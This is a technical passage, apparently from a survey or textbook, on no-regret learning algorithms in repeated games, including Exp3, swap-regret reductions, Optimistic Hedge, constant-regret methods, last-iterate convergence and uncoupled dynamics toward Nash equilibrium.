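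The choice between recording payoffs and recording losses matters when the player has to estimate them, though not under full feedback. A player who estimates losses would leave both probabilities at 0.5 after drawing Top, whose loss was 0. After drawing Bottom, whose loss was 1, it would cut Bottom's probability to 0.45. Taking an action can then never raise its probability, which pushes the player towards actions it has neglected. With payoff estimates, an action's probability never falls when the player takes it, so the player might settle on a mediocre action too early. Auer and colleagues guard against this by choosing uniformly at random in a fraction γ of the rounds. In their version η = γ/K, so the example has γ = 0.2, and Top's new probability is 0.54 instead of 0.55.

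### How much regret Exp3 allows

The version with losses has a short proof, because the bound for Hedge, before we put in a limit on the losses, holds for losses of any size as long as none is negative. It therefore applies to the estimated losses. On average, the sum in the bound now grows by

$$\sum_a p_t(a)\,\frac{\ell_t(a)^2}{p_t(a)}=\sum_a\ell_t(a)^2\;\le\;K$$

in each round. The estimates are large only for actions that the player rarely takes, so the two factors of $p_t(a)$ cancel; *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the same explanation. The total is at most KT, where full feedback had T. With η = $\sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$, expected regret is at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) also gives a version for an unknown number of rounds, in which the learning rate falls over time and the bound is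 larger by a factor of √2.

These bounds are for the average over many runs, and single runs can be much worse. Auer and colleagues calculate that the variance of the original Exp3's total payoff is about $T^{3/2}$, so its regret could be as large as $T^{3/4}$. For 10,000 rounds, that is 1,000, compared with 100 for $\sqrt{T}$. Their modified algorithm, Exp3.P, adds a bonus to its estimates for actions it plays with low probability. It keeps regret within logarithmic factors of $\sqrt{KT}$ with a probability as close to 1 as the player likes. This guarantee is more useful for the previous section's theorems, which concern regret in the actual record of play.

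Auer and colleagues show that a player that never sees the payoff table of a repeated game can still keep its average payoff after $T$ rounds from falling below the value of the game by more than order $1/\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms.

### The cost of missing feedback

Auer and colleagues also prove that for any bandit algorithm there are payoffs that cause an expected regret of at least

$$\tfrac1{20}\min\{\sqrt{KT},\,T\}.$$

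A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose every action gives a payoff of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one that does so with probability 1/2 + δ. The player must try an action about 1/δ² times to notice the difference, so checking all K actions takes about K/δ² rounds. If δ is about $\sqrt{K/T}$, T rounds are barely enough. The player misses the good action in a large share of the rounds and loses δ on average each time, so its regret is of order δT = $\sqrt{KT}$. Under full feedback, every round tests all K actions at once.

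Exp3's bound exceeds this limit by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln K}$, and Auer and colleagues left open whether the gap could be closed. *Online Learning* (2019) closes it by replacing the exponential weights with a different rule for turning estimates into probabilities. Missing feedback therefore multiplies regret by about $\sqrt K$ and multiplies the number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret by about $K$. With 100 actions, the bounds above guarantee an average regret of at most 0.05 after about 3,700 rounds for Hedge and 370,000 for Exp3.

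### Why exploration is necessary but not sufficient

Suppose the column player always chooses Right and the row player, who doesn't know the table, always plays Bottom and earns 1. Bottom is the row player's best choice, because Top would earn it −1. But if the top-right cell contained 2 instead, the row player would see exactly the same payoffs and have a regret of 1 per round. It can tell the two tables apart only by trying Top. It also has to keep trying Top, because the column player may start playing differently.

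Q-learners usually explore with a rule called epsilon-greedy. In a game with one state and no weight on future rewards, the Q-learner's table has one number for each action. Each time the player takes an action, that action's number moves a fraction α of the way towards the payoff. The player chooses the action with the highest number with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random.

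If ε = 0.1 in the two-by-two game, the row player takes its current favourite with probability 0.95. A column player who has watched the game can work out the same table of numbers and answer the favourite as it would answer a deterministic rule. The row player then averages at most −0.95 + 0.05 × 2 = −0.85. One of the two rows would have averaged at least 0.2 against the same columns, so the row player's regret stays above 1 per round however long the game lasts. Reducing ε over time makes this worse, because the player becomes more predictable. With a constant ε, the row player loses payoff even against an opponent who always plays Right, because it takes Top in 5% of rounds and each time gets 2 less than Bottom would have given.

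Both Exp3 and the Q-learner randomise, so randomness alone does not explain the difference. A tiny change in the Q-learner's estimates can move an action's probability from 0.05 to 0.95, whereas Hedge's probabilities change only slightly each round if its learning rate is small. Hedge's regret bound holds even if an opponent knows its current probabilities. Epsilon-greedy Q-learning also does not correct for how rarely it tries an action. With α = 0.1, its estimate for the favoured action moves halfway to a new value in about seven rounds, while its estimate for the other action takes about 130.

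A Q-learner can still do well against opponents that do not exploit it, and Q-learners that set prices sometimes keep them high together. Even a deterministic rule can work well if each action's payoffs come from a fixed distribution. For example, UCB1 always plays the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and Seldin proves that its regret against the action with the best expected payoff grows only logarithmically with T. But none of these results is a no-regret guarantee, which must hold whatever the other players do.

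### From external regret to swap regret

To reach correlated equilibrium, players need low swap regret, and Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to get it from external-regret learners. The player runs K copies of an algorithm such as Hedge, one for each action. Copy j proposes a mixed strategy $q_j$ to play in place of action j. The player combines the proposals by finding probabilities p that satisfy

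$$p(a)=\sum_j p(j)\,q_j(a)\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

Suppose the copy for Top proposes Top with probability 0.6, and the copy for Bottom proposes Top with probability 0.3. The player then chooses Top with probability 3/7, because 3/7 × 0.6 + 4/7 × 0.3 = 3/7. After the round, the copy for each action j receives every action's loss multiplied by p(j), the probability with which the player chooses j.

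Because of the equation, the player can either draw action j directly or draw copy j with the same probability and follow its proposal, and the resulting distribution over actions is the same. Copy j's external regret therefore measures how much the player would have gained by replacing action j with its best substitute, and the sum over all copies is the swap regret. The copies share the T rounds, and their regrets add up to order $\sqrt{KT\log K}$. The player must also solve the equation in every round, and *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* identifies this step as the reason that total computing time grows as K³.

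In 2023, two groups independently found a method that doesn't need a copy for each action. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, by Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, arranges the copies in a tree, and *Fast swap regret minimization*, by Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein, uses nearly the same construction. The player runs a few copies that learn at different speeds. With three copies and 1,000 rounds, the fastest updates every round and restarts every 10 rounds, the next updates every 10 rounds and restarts every 100, and the slowest updates every 100 rounds and never restarts. Each update uses the average payoffs since the last one. In every round, the player mixes the three current strategies equally.

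The copy that updates every 10 rounds keeps the same strategy within each block of 10, so no swap rule could have earned more than the best single action for each block. Its external regret is at most ε, so it earned nearly as much as the best single action for each block of 100. A swap rule could therefore have gained at most ε plus the difference between these two benchmarks. The same reasoning applies to the other copies with their own block lengths. When we add the three bounds, the intermediate benchmarks cancel, leaving 3ε plus the difference between the best action in every round and the best single action over all 1,000 rounds. That difference is at most 1, and each copy accounts for a third of the play, so swap regret is at most ε + 1/3. In general, d copies that each make M updates before restarting need $M^d$ rounds and have a swap regret of at most ε + 1/d.

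The following table compares the number of rounds sufficient for an average regret of ε, leaving out constant factors:

| | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **External regret (Hedge, Exp3)** | log K / ε² | K log K / ε² |
| **Swap regret, one copy per action** | K log K / ε² | K² log K / ε² |
| **Swap regret, tree of copies** | (log K / ε²)^O(1/ε) | K (log K / ε)^O(1/ε) |

The tree greatly reduces the dependence on K, but the number of rounds grows exponentially as ε shrinks. For 1,000 actions and a swap regret of 0.2, ten copies with an external regret of 0.1 each would need about 10³¹ rounds by this bound, while Blum and Mansour's method needs a few hundred thousand. The tree works better when a rough approximation is enough and the number of actions is enormous, as in extensive-form games, where each complete plan of play counts as one action.

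With full feedback, the improvement also depends on measuring regret by the player's probabilities instead of the actions it draws. If there are more actions than rounds, a player may draw a different action every time, and a swap rule could then replace each draw with the best action for that round. Dagan and colleagues note that Blum and Mansour's lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ still applies to regret measured by the drawn actions. However, low regret in terms of probabilities is enough to find a correlated equilibrium, because the referee can pick a past round and draw from the players' strategies in that round.

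Some trade-off between K and ε is unavoidable. Dagan and colleagues prove that a learner needs either nearly K/ε² rounds or a number exponential in a power of 1/ε. The exponents in their upper and lower bounds do not quite match. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) extends the lower bound to bandit problems in which each action combines d yes-or-no choices. For some of these problems, average swap regret cannot fall faster than $1/\log^6T$ until the number of rounds is exponential in a power of d.

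## How fast do the learners approach equilibrium, and does play itself settle?

The regret bounds so far hold against any opponent. With regret of order √T, the distance of average play from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. In self-play the opponents are learners too, and they change their strategies only a little each round. Learning rules that exploit this converge much faster if every player sees the payoffs of all its actions. Even when the average converges quickly, the strategies used in each round may not settle. With ordinary Hedge, they move away from equilibrium even in the two-by-two game.

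### Forecasting the next payoff

Optimistic Hedge adds a forecast of the coming round to Hedge's record of past losses. The forecast is that the last round's losses will occur again, so the most recent losses count twice. After each round, the player replaces the old forecast with the actual losses and adds a new forecast, which gives

$$x^{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;x^t(a)\,\exp\!\big(-\eta\,[\,2\ell^t(a)-\ell^{t-1}(a)\,]\big).$$

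Suppose the column player of the two-by-two game lowers its probability of Left from 0.5 to 0.45. Top's expected advantage over Bottom falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Hedge raises the log-odds of Top by 0.25η. Optimistic Hedge uses twice the new advantage minus the old one, 2 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 0, and leaves the log-odds unchanged, as Hedge would if the advantage fell by another 0.25 to zero.

Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, show why this helps. With payoffs between 0 and 1, they prove that a player's regret is at most

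$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\eta\sum_t\|u^t-u^{t-1}\|_\infty^2-\frac{1}{4\eta}\sum_t\|x^t-x^{t-1}\|_1^2 ,$$

where $u^t$ lists the expected payoffs of the player's K actions in round t. The first sum measures the forecast errors, and the second measures how much the player itself has moved. In a game, a player's expected payoffs change only when other players change their strategies. Each movement therefore adds to the other players' bounds and subtracts from the mover's own. With n players and η = 1/(2(n − 1)), the subtractions are large enough to cancel the forecast errors when we add up the bounds, and the sum of all regrets never exceeds 2n(n − 1) ln K.

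This is enough in a two-player zero-sum game, because the exploitability of the average strategies equals the sum of the players' average regrets. For the two-by-two game, the bound on total regret is 4 ln 2, or 8.3 in the original payoffs. After 1,000 rounds the exploitability is therefore at most 0.0083, whereas the bounds for ordinary Hedge guarantee only that it is at most 0.22.

In general-sum games, the largest individual regret determines how close play is to equilibrium, and the sum of regrets can be small even when one is large, because others can be negative. Syrgkanis and colleagues therefore bound each player's regret separately. Each player's strategy changes by at most 2η per round, so forecast errors add at most 4η³(n − 1)²T to a player's regret. A learning rate proportional to $T^{-1/4}$ balances this against the first term of the regret bound, so each player's regret is at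 most $(\ln K+4)\sqrt{n-1}\,T^{1/4}$.

Ordinary Hedge cannot match this. Xi Chen and Binghui Peng proved in 2020 that its regret can be of order $\sqrt{T}$ even when two Hedge players play a game with two actions each. They also improved the regret bound for Optimistic Hedge to order $T^{1/6}$ in two-player games.

### From a power of T to its logarithm

*Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, 2021) reduced the regret bound for Optimistic Hedge to order $n\log K\log^4T$. It uses a sharper inequality, under which regret stays low if a player's losses vary less from round to round than between its actions. Only fast oscillations in the losses could violate this condition.

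To rule them out, the proof looks at the differences between successive losses, the differences between those differences, and so on. A sequence that alternates between 1 and −1 has first differences of size 2, second differences of size 4 and third differences of size 8. When everyone uses Optimistic Hedge with a small learning rate, the differences shrink exponentially as the order increases, and the proof tracks them up to order log T. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) sharpens these estimates enough to allow a larger learning rate, and obtains a regret bound of $\sqrt n\log K\log T$.

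Other methods keep one player's negative regret from offsetting another's positive regret in the sum. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning Dynamics for General Convex Games* (2022) adds a variable between 0 and 1 that scales the whole strategy. Regret in this "lifted" space equals ordinary regret when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Because these regrets are never negative, a bound on their sum also bounds each of them. Each player's regret then grows only as log T, but it is proportional to the number of actions.

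*Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025) lowers a player's learning rate when its regret becomes very negative. Such a player is doing better than any fixed action would have done, so it can learn more slowly. Its slower learning makes the other players' payoffs easier to predict. The method replaces the factor K with log²K. *Cautious Optimism* (2025) extends the method from multiplicative weights to a broad class of learning rules.

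### Regret that stops growing

Between August and November 2026, several papers removed the dependence on T altogether. ECHO-OFTRL (Liu and colleagues) and HOOD (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026, *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism*) combine the lifted space with more elaborate forecasts. Optimistic Hedge forecasts that payoffs will stay the same. A second-order forecast extends their current rate of change, and higher orders also account for changes in that rate. ECHO-OFTRL uses order n and HOOD uses order n + 1.

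The number of players matters because one player's movement changes another's payoffs, which makes that player move, and so on. In the proof for HOOD, each further order of difference traces this chain back one more step. Once a player appears in the chain a second time, terms already in the bound control its movement. With n players, some player must appear twice within n + 1 steps.

High-order forecasts can also amplify oscillations. Simply repeating the differencing n times can amplify them by a factor of up to $2^n$, which is 1,024 for ten players. Liu and colleagues replace each difference with one based on an exponential moving average, which keeps the factor below e ≈ 2.72 for any number of players. HOOD discounts older payoffs for the same purpose.

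These bounds do not grow with T, but they are very large. HOOD's regret is at most $45(n+1)^3(16+4\ln K+\ln^2K)$ for payoffs between −1 and 1. With two players and two actions each, this is about 23,400, and Hedge's bound is lower for about the first 100 million rounds. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, get a much smaller constant with a forecast of order one. Their method, MORM, is a form of regret matching in which the last round's payoffs multiply the weight of each action. Its bound is $96\sqrt n(2+\ln K)$ for payoffs between 0 and 1. In the same two-player case this is about 366, and Hedge's bound exceeds it after about 96,000 rounds.

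Optimistic Hedge also has constant regret. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, proves this for any sufficiently small fixed learning rate, but the proof does not establish how large the constant is. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, then showed that its size depends on the number of players. With two players, a learning rate proportional to 1/K keeps regret at order K log K. With three, for every fixed learning rate up to some constant, there is a game in which some player's regret becomes exponential in K. Unless the learning rate is exponentially small, the game can be chosen so that this regret grows in proportion to T.

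Regret can grow because a forecast based on the last round comes too late when payoffs oscillate quickly. Dagan and colleagues calculate that a small oscillation advancing by an angle ω each round changes regret at a rate proportional to 1/2 − cos ω. Oscillations with a period of more than six rounds therefore reduce regret, and shorter ones increase it. In their game, two players repeat a four-round cycle while a third watches and accumulates regret. With a low learning rate, strategies can only oscillate slowly at first, so the two players have successive blocks of eight actions, with each block oscillating twice as fast as the one before. This result is compatible with the logarithmic bound, which requires a lower learning rate when T is larger.

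Ha and Luo avoid the exponential constant by letting the learning rate vary. In their Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge (CAOH), player i sets

$$\frac1{\eta_i^{t+1}}=\sqrt{\beta^2+\Big(\frac{\hat R_i^t}{16(1+\ln K)}\Big)^2},\qquad \beta=128\sqrt n .$$

Here $\hat R_i^t$ is the player's "soft regret", which compares its losses with those of a smoothed version of the best action. The player lowers its learning rate when soft regret is far from zero, in particular when it has done unusually well. Ordinary regret would not work because losses from rarely used bad actions would raise it, which would lower the learning rate and keep those actions in use. CAOH matches MORM's dependence on n and K, with a larger constant. It also has an efficient version for extensive-form games, which MORM does not yet have.

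The table gives the order of each player's regret when all n players use the same method:

| Method | Source | Regret after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic learning | Syrgkanis and colleagues | √n · log K · T^(1/4) |
| Optimistic Hedge | Daskalakis and colleagues | n · log K · log⁴T |
| Lifted optimistic learning | *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning Dynamics for General Convex Games* | n · K · log T |
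| Cautious optimism | *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* | n · log²K · log T |
| Optimistic Hedge, rate set by T | Ha | √n · log K · log T |
| ECHO-OFTRL | Liu and colleagues | n²¹ · log⁴K |
| HOOD | Abbadi and colleagues | n³ · log²K |
| MORM | Soleymani and Piliouras | √n · log K |
| Optimistic Hedge, fixed rate | Dagan and colleagues | K · log K for two players; can be exponential in nK for three or more |
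| CAOH | Ha and Luo | √n · log K |

### What the fast rates assume

All these results assume a demanding form of full feedback, in which each player sees the exact expected payoff of every action against the others' mixed strategies. Seeing what every action would have earned against the actions actually drawn is not enough. In the two-by-two game, if the column player keeps its probability of Left at 2/5, Top's expected payoff stays at 1/5, but its payoff against the actual draws jumps between 2 and −1. The payoff from one draw is therefore a poor forecast of the payoff from the next, however slowly the strategies change.

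Bandit feedback makes the forecasts even worse. Abbadi and colleagues note that without full feedback, the standard lower bounds rule out constant regret except in very special cases. A model-free player that learns only from its own rewards therefore generally has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. The fast methods suit programs that can compute expected payoffs from the rules of the game.

The bounds also assume that all players use the same method. HOOD, MORM and CAOH have versions that still guarantee regret of order √T against arbitrary opponents, but Soleymani and Piliouras list no such guarantee for ECHO-OFTRL.

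### Why averages are awkward for neural networks

The results so far in this section concern average play. When strategies are stored in a table, a program can easily keep a running average. A neural network represents a strategy through its parameters, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their strategies. For example, suppose a strategy has a single parameter, the log-odds of playing Top. Strategies that play Top with probabilities 0.99 and 0.5 have parameters 4.6 and 0. The average parameter, 2.3, gives Top a probability of 0.91, while the average of the two strategies gives it 0.745.

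To play its average strategy, a program could store all its past networks and draw one at random for each game, but this takes a lot of memory. It could also train a second network to imitate the average. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* that this second network introduces errors of its own, and that poor early strategies remain part of any average. If the last iterate converged, the program could simply play its final strategy.

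### Why play circles the equilibrium

To see what the current strategies do, let x be the probability of Top and y the probability of Left in the two-by-two game, and let the players update continuously in tiny steps. Top's advantage over Bottom is 5y − 2, and Left costs the column player 5x − 2 more than Right. Under multiplicative weights, the log-odds therefore change at the rates

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=5y-2,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=2-5x .$$

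If the column player favours Left, the row player shifts towards Top. The column player then retreats to Right, which makes Bottom attractive, and so on. To find out whether this chase approaches the equilibrium, we need a measure of distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium strategy x* to the current strategy x is

$$\mathrm{KL}(x^*\|x)=\sum_a x^*(a)\ln\frac{x^*(a)}{x(a)},$$

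which is zero only when the two are equal. From the equations above, the row player's divergence changes at the rate 5(x − 2/5)(y − 2/5), and the column player's at exactly minus that rate. Their sum never changes, so the players go round the equilibrium on a closed curve. If both start at 1/2, each probability swings between about 0.27 and 0.54 for ever. After a full circuit the log-odds of Top are back where they began, so 5y − 2 must have averaged zero, and the average of y is exactly 2/5. The average strategies are at equilibrium although the players never are.

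*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that play cycles in any two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. The result covers "follow the regularised leader", a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights. In continuous time, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The players' average regret still falls as 1/t, so low regret does not prevent cycling. If some actions belong to no equilibrium, the players gradually abandon them and then cycle among the rest. Play can settle only if the game has a unique equilibrium and that equilibrium involves no randomisation.

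In discrete rounds, play spirals away from the equilibrium. Each Hedge player moves in the direction that was right for the current strategies and slightly overshoots the curve. The two changes in divergence no longer cancel, leaving about η²/2 times the variance of each player's payoffs across its actions, which is never negative. A smaller learning rate η therefore slows the spiral but cannot reverse it. With η = 0.1 and both players at 1/2, a single round raises the total divergence from 0.0403 to 0.0409. Near the equilibrium, a circuit takes about 53 rounds, and each circuit is about 46% wider than the one before.

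James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that multiplicative weights moves away from such equilibria towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds the same drift when learning includes random draws.

### Optimism and the last iterate

Optimistic forecasts counteract the overshooting because each player reacts to where its opponent's strategy is heading. In the two-by-two game with η = 0.1, each circuit of Optimistic Hedge near the equilibrium is about 32% narrower than the one before.

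*On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) derives a more general result from the inequality of Syrgkanis and colleagues. In a two-player zero-sum game, the sum of the players' regrets cannot be negative, so the movement terms subtracted in that inequality cannot become too large. If optimistic learners use a small enough learning rate, their squared movements add up to at most 16 ln K over all rounds, so they must eventually almost stop moving.

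A player whose strategy has almost stopped changing can still be far from equilibrium. Hedge changes a probability in proportion to its current size. If an action's probability is close to zero, it can stay there long after the action becomes the better choice, because the player's record still includes all the earlier rounds in which the action did badly. Optimistic Hedge has the same weakness. It converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, but Yang Cai and colleagues proved in 2024 that no single rate holds for all games. For any small number δ, they found a two-by-two game in which the exploitability of the players' current strategies is still above a fixed constant after about 1/δ rounds.

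Optimistic gradient steps avoid this problem. The player keeps a base strategy g, and Π denotes the nearest valid set of probabilities:

$$x^t=\Pi\big(g^{t-1}+\eta\,u^{t-1}\big),\qquad g^t=\Pi\big(g^{t-1}+\eta\,u^t\big).$$

Once the projection has set an action's probability to zero, further bad results can't lower it, so the action can return as soon as its payoff improves. Cai, Argyris Oikonomou and Weiqiang Zheng proved in 2022 that the exploitability of the current strategies falls as 1/√T for this method. This is slower than the 1/T rate for the average of optimistic play.

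Players can also look further ahead before they move. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) describes a version of multiplicative weights in which the divergence falls in every round until play nears equilibrium and then converges. The proof covers games with a unique equilibrium.

### Pulling play towards a reference strategy

Julien Perolat and colleagues took a different approach in 2021, now often called reward transformation. They change the game so that play converges to its equilibrium, find that equilibrium, and then change the game again. The changed game penalizes each player for departing from a reference strategy r. In the version with Kullback–Leibler divergence, action a gives a reward of $u(a)-\mu\ln\frac{x(a)}{r(a)}$, where x is the player's current strategy and μ sets the size of the penalty. This lowers the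 reward for any action that the player uses more often than the reference strategy does.

The changed game has a single equilibrium $\hat z$. If z stands for both players' current strategies and D for the sum of their divergences, continuous-time multiplicative weights now satisfies

$$\frac{d}{dt}D(\hat z,z)=-\mu\,\big[D(\hat z,z)+D(z,\hat z)\big].$$

The terms that made the players cycle still cancel, and the penalty leaves a negative remainder. The distance to $\hat z$ therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$.

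But $\hat z$ is not the equilibrium of the original game. In the two-by-two game, the equilibrium is (x, y) = (0.4, 0.4), while $\hat z$ is (0.49, 0.39) with μ = 1 and a reference of 1/2 for both players. The remedy is to solve again, using each solution as the next reference. The next four solutions are (0.43, 0.35), (0.39, 0.37), (0.38, 0.39) and (0.39, 0.41), and the divergence from the equilibrium falls by more than half each time. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the error of each solution as proportional to μ and to the distance of the reference from equilibrium, so a closer reference produces a closer solution (*Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*). DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, combines this method with neural networks.

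Someone has to choose μ and decide when to move the reference. A stronger pull makes each stage converge faster but to a less accurate solution. Ren and colleagues report that poor choices make learning converge slowly, oscillate or stall. They apply reward transformation to regret matching and adjust both settings during learning. They prove that the last iterate of the general framework eventually converges, but their 1/√T rate applies only to the best strategy found so far, and a player may not know which one that is.

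Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes the pull in each update. The reference r is the "magnet". Every round, the player chooses the strategy x that maximises

$$\eta\sum_a u^t(a)\,x(a)-\eta\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(x\|r)-\mathrm{KL}(x\|x^t).$$

The first term favours actions with high payoffs, the second keeps the player near the magnet, and the third limits the change from the current strategy. The solution is

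$$x^{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\Big[x^t(a)\,r(a)^{\eta\mu}\,e^{\eta u^t(a)}\Big]^{1/(1+\eta\mu)} ,$$

which becomes ordinary Hedge when μ = 0. Let L be the largest absolute payoff in a two-player zero-sum game. If η is at most μ/L², the theorem of Sokota and colleagues gives

$$D(\hat z,z^{t+1})\;\le\;\Big(\frac1{1+\eta\mu}\Big)^{t}D(\hat z,z^1).$$

In the two-by-two game L is 2, so μ = 1 allows η = 1/4, and the divergence from $\hat z$ falls by at least a fifth every round. Unlike the continuous-time calculation, this holds for discrete rounds of play, and the player needs no forecast. Play again converges to the biased equilibrium $\hat z$, which with a uniform magnet is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but still make mistakes. To approach a Nash equilibrium, players must gradually reduce μ or move the magnet, and the theorem for a fixed game does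 not establish how fast they can do so. Several neural policy-gradient methods use penalties of this kind.

### Convergence without a reference

Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, argue that the reference strategy is unnecessary. They return to the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, a classical model from evolutionary game theory. Let $\bar u$ be a player's current expected payoff. Each action's probability changes at the rate

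$$\dot x(a)=[u(a)-\bar u]_+-x(a)\sum_b[u(b)-\bar u]_+ .$$

The Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule adds probability to actions that do better than the current strategy and removes it from all actions in proportion to their current probabilities. Unlike multiplicative weights, it can quickly bring back an action that the player has almost abandoned. If Top has probability 0.01 and an advantage of 0.5 over Bottom, multiplicative weights raises Top's probability at a rate of 0.005, while the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule raises it at a rate of 0.49.

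In zero-sum games, the sum of the squared gains $[u(a)-\bar u]_+$ falls steadily until no player can profit from deviating. With the decreasing step sizes that Zhang and Stella use for discrete rounds, this sum falls as $t^{-2/3}$, so the gains fall as $t^{-1/3}$. This is slower than the 1/√T rate for average play under ordinary Hedge.

Noisy payoffs also limit how close the players can get to equilibrium. At equilibrium, no action that a player uses is better than its current strategy, but noisy estimates will usually make some action look better. The rule reacts only to apparent gains, so positive and negative errors do not cancel. Zhang and Stella prove that play ends up in a neighbourhood of equilibrium whose size depends on the noise. In their tests on rock-paper-scissors with continuously changing payoffs, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics stayed closer to the moving equilibrium than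 a method with a reference strategy. This test favours methods without a reference, because a method with one has to keep updating it as the game changes.

### When players see only their own rewards

The last iterate is hardest to control under bandit feedback. Côme Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that in two-player zero-sum games with this feedback, no uncoupled method can guarantee that the exploitability of its current strategies falls faster than $T^{-1/4}$. They also give two methods, one of which uses regularisation, that achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier guarantee was $T^{-1/8}$. Average strategies can reach $T^{-1/2}$, so, ignoring constants, an exploitability of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average and 100 million for the last iterate.

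The players cannot get around this by experimenting first and solving the game afterwards. If both choose at random in the two-by-two game, the row player learns that Top earns 0.5 on average and Bottom earns 0. Since it does not see the column player's choices, it cannot reconstruct the four payoffs, and from the averages alone it would wrongly conclude that it should always play Top.

Strict equilibria are much easier to reach. An equilibrium is strict if any player who switched alone would do worse, as when two drivers both keep left. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *The convergence rate of regularized learning in games*, show that the current strategies of many common learning rules converge to a strict equilibrium once they are close enough. Exponential weights with a constant step size converge exponentially fast, and projection-based methods reach the equilibrium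 in a finite number of rounds. The type of feedback does not affect these rates, because near a strict equilibrium one action is clearly better than the others, and players can eventually identify it even from noisy estimates. The result is local and holds with high probability, and the starting point can determine which equilibrium the players reach. It does not apply to the two-by-two game, or to any other game whose only equilibria require players to randomise.

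## Which equilibria can learning not find efficiently?

In general-sum games, low regret leads to correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, and play reaches Nash equilibrium only in special cases such as potential games. Better learning rules cannot fully remove this limitation, because a player who knows only its own payoffs lacks information about where the Nash equilibrium is, and even a player who knows every payoff may need an impractical amount of computation to find it.

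### Players who know only their own payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no rule in a broad class of uncoupled, continuous-time rules converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single Nash equilibrium. Under these rules, the rate at which each player changes its mixed strategy may depend only on its own payoffs and everyone's current mixed strategies.

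Equilibria in which players randomise are the hard ones to learn. In the two-by-two game's equilibrium, the column player chooses Left with probability 2/5 because this makes the row player indifferent between Top and Bottom. This probability depends on the row player's payoffs, which an uncoupled column player doesn't know.

A game with three players shows why this prevents convergence. Each player shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Player 1 earns a for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, so it is indifferent when player 2 shows heads with probability 1/(1 + a). Similar numbers b and c describe the payoffs of players 2 and 3. If $x_i$ is player i's probability of heads, the only Nash equilibrium is

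$$x_1=\frac1{1+c},\qquad x_2=\frac1{1+a},\qquad x_3=\frac1{1+b}.$$

A rule that converges in all these games must stay put at each game's equilibrium. Now keep a fixed and vary b and c. The equilibrium values of $x_3$ and $x_1$ move, but player 1's rule stays the same because it depends only on a. Player 1 must therefore stay put whenever $x_2=1/(1+a)$, for all nearby values of $x_1$ and $x_3$. Close to equilibrium, its rate of change can only be proportional to player 2's distance from equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to the other two players. If $\xi_i$ is player i's displacement from equilibrium, then to first order

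$$\dot\xi_1=\alpha\,\xi_2,\qquad \dot\xi_2=\beta\,\xi_3,\qquad \dot\xi_3=\gamma\,\xi_1 .$$

The solutions are combinations of terms $e^{\lambda t}$ with $\lambda^3=\alpha\beta\gamma$. If this product is nonzero, at least one of its cube roots has a positive real part, so some small displacements from the equilibrium grow.

The theorem assumes that the rule is deterministic, does not change over time and uses no memory beyond the current strategies. The rates of change must also be smooth, and no λ may have a real part of zero, which excludes the case αβγ = 0. Finally, each player's payoffs must be able to vary independently of the others'. This condition fails in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's payoffs determine the other's, so the theorem does not conflict with the last-iterate results for those games.

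*Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that players who remember the last two rounds and sometimes choose at random can find a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises, if the game has one. A player repeats its action if no player changed action between those two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise it chooses at random. The search is blind, so with ten players, two actions each and a single such equilibrium, all ten must hit it by chance twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds.

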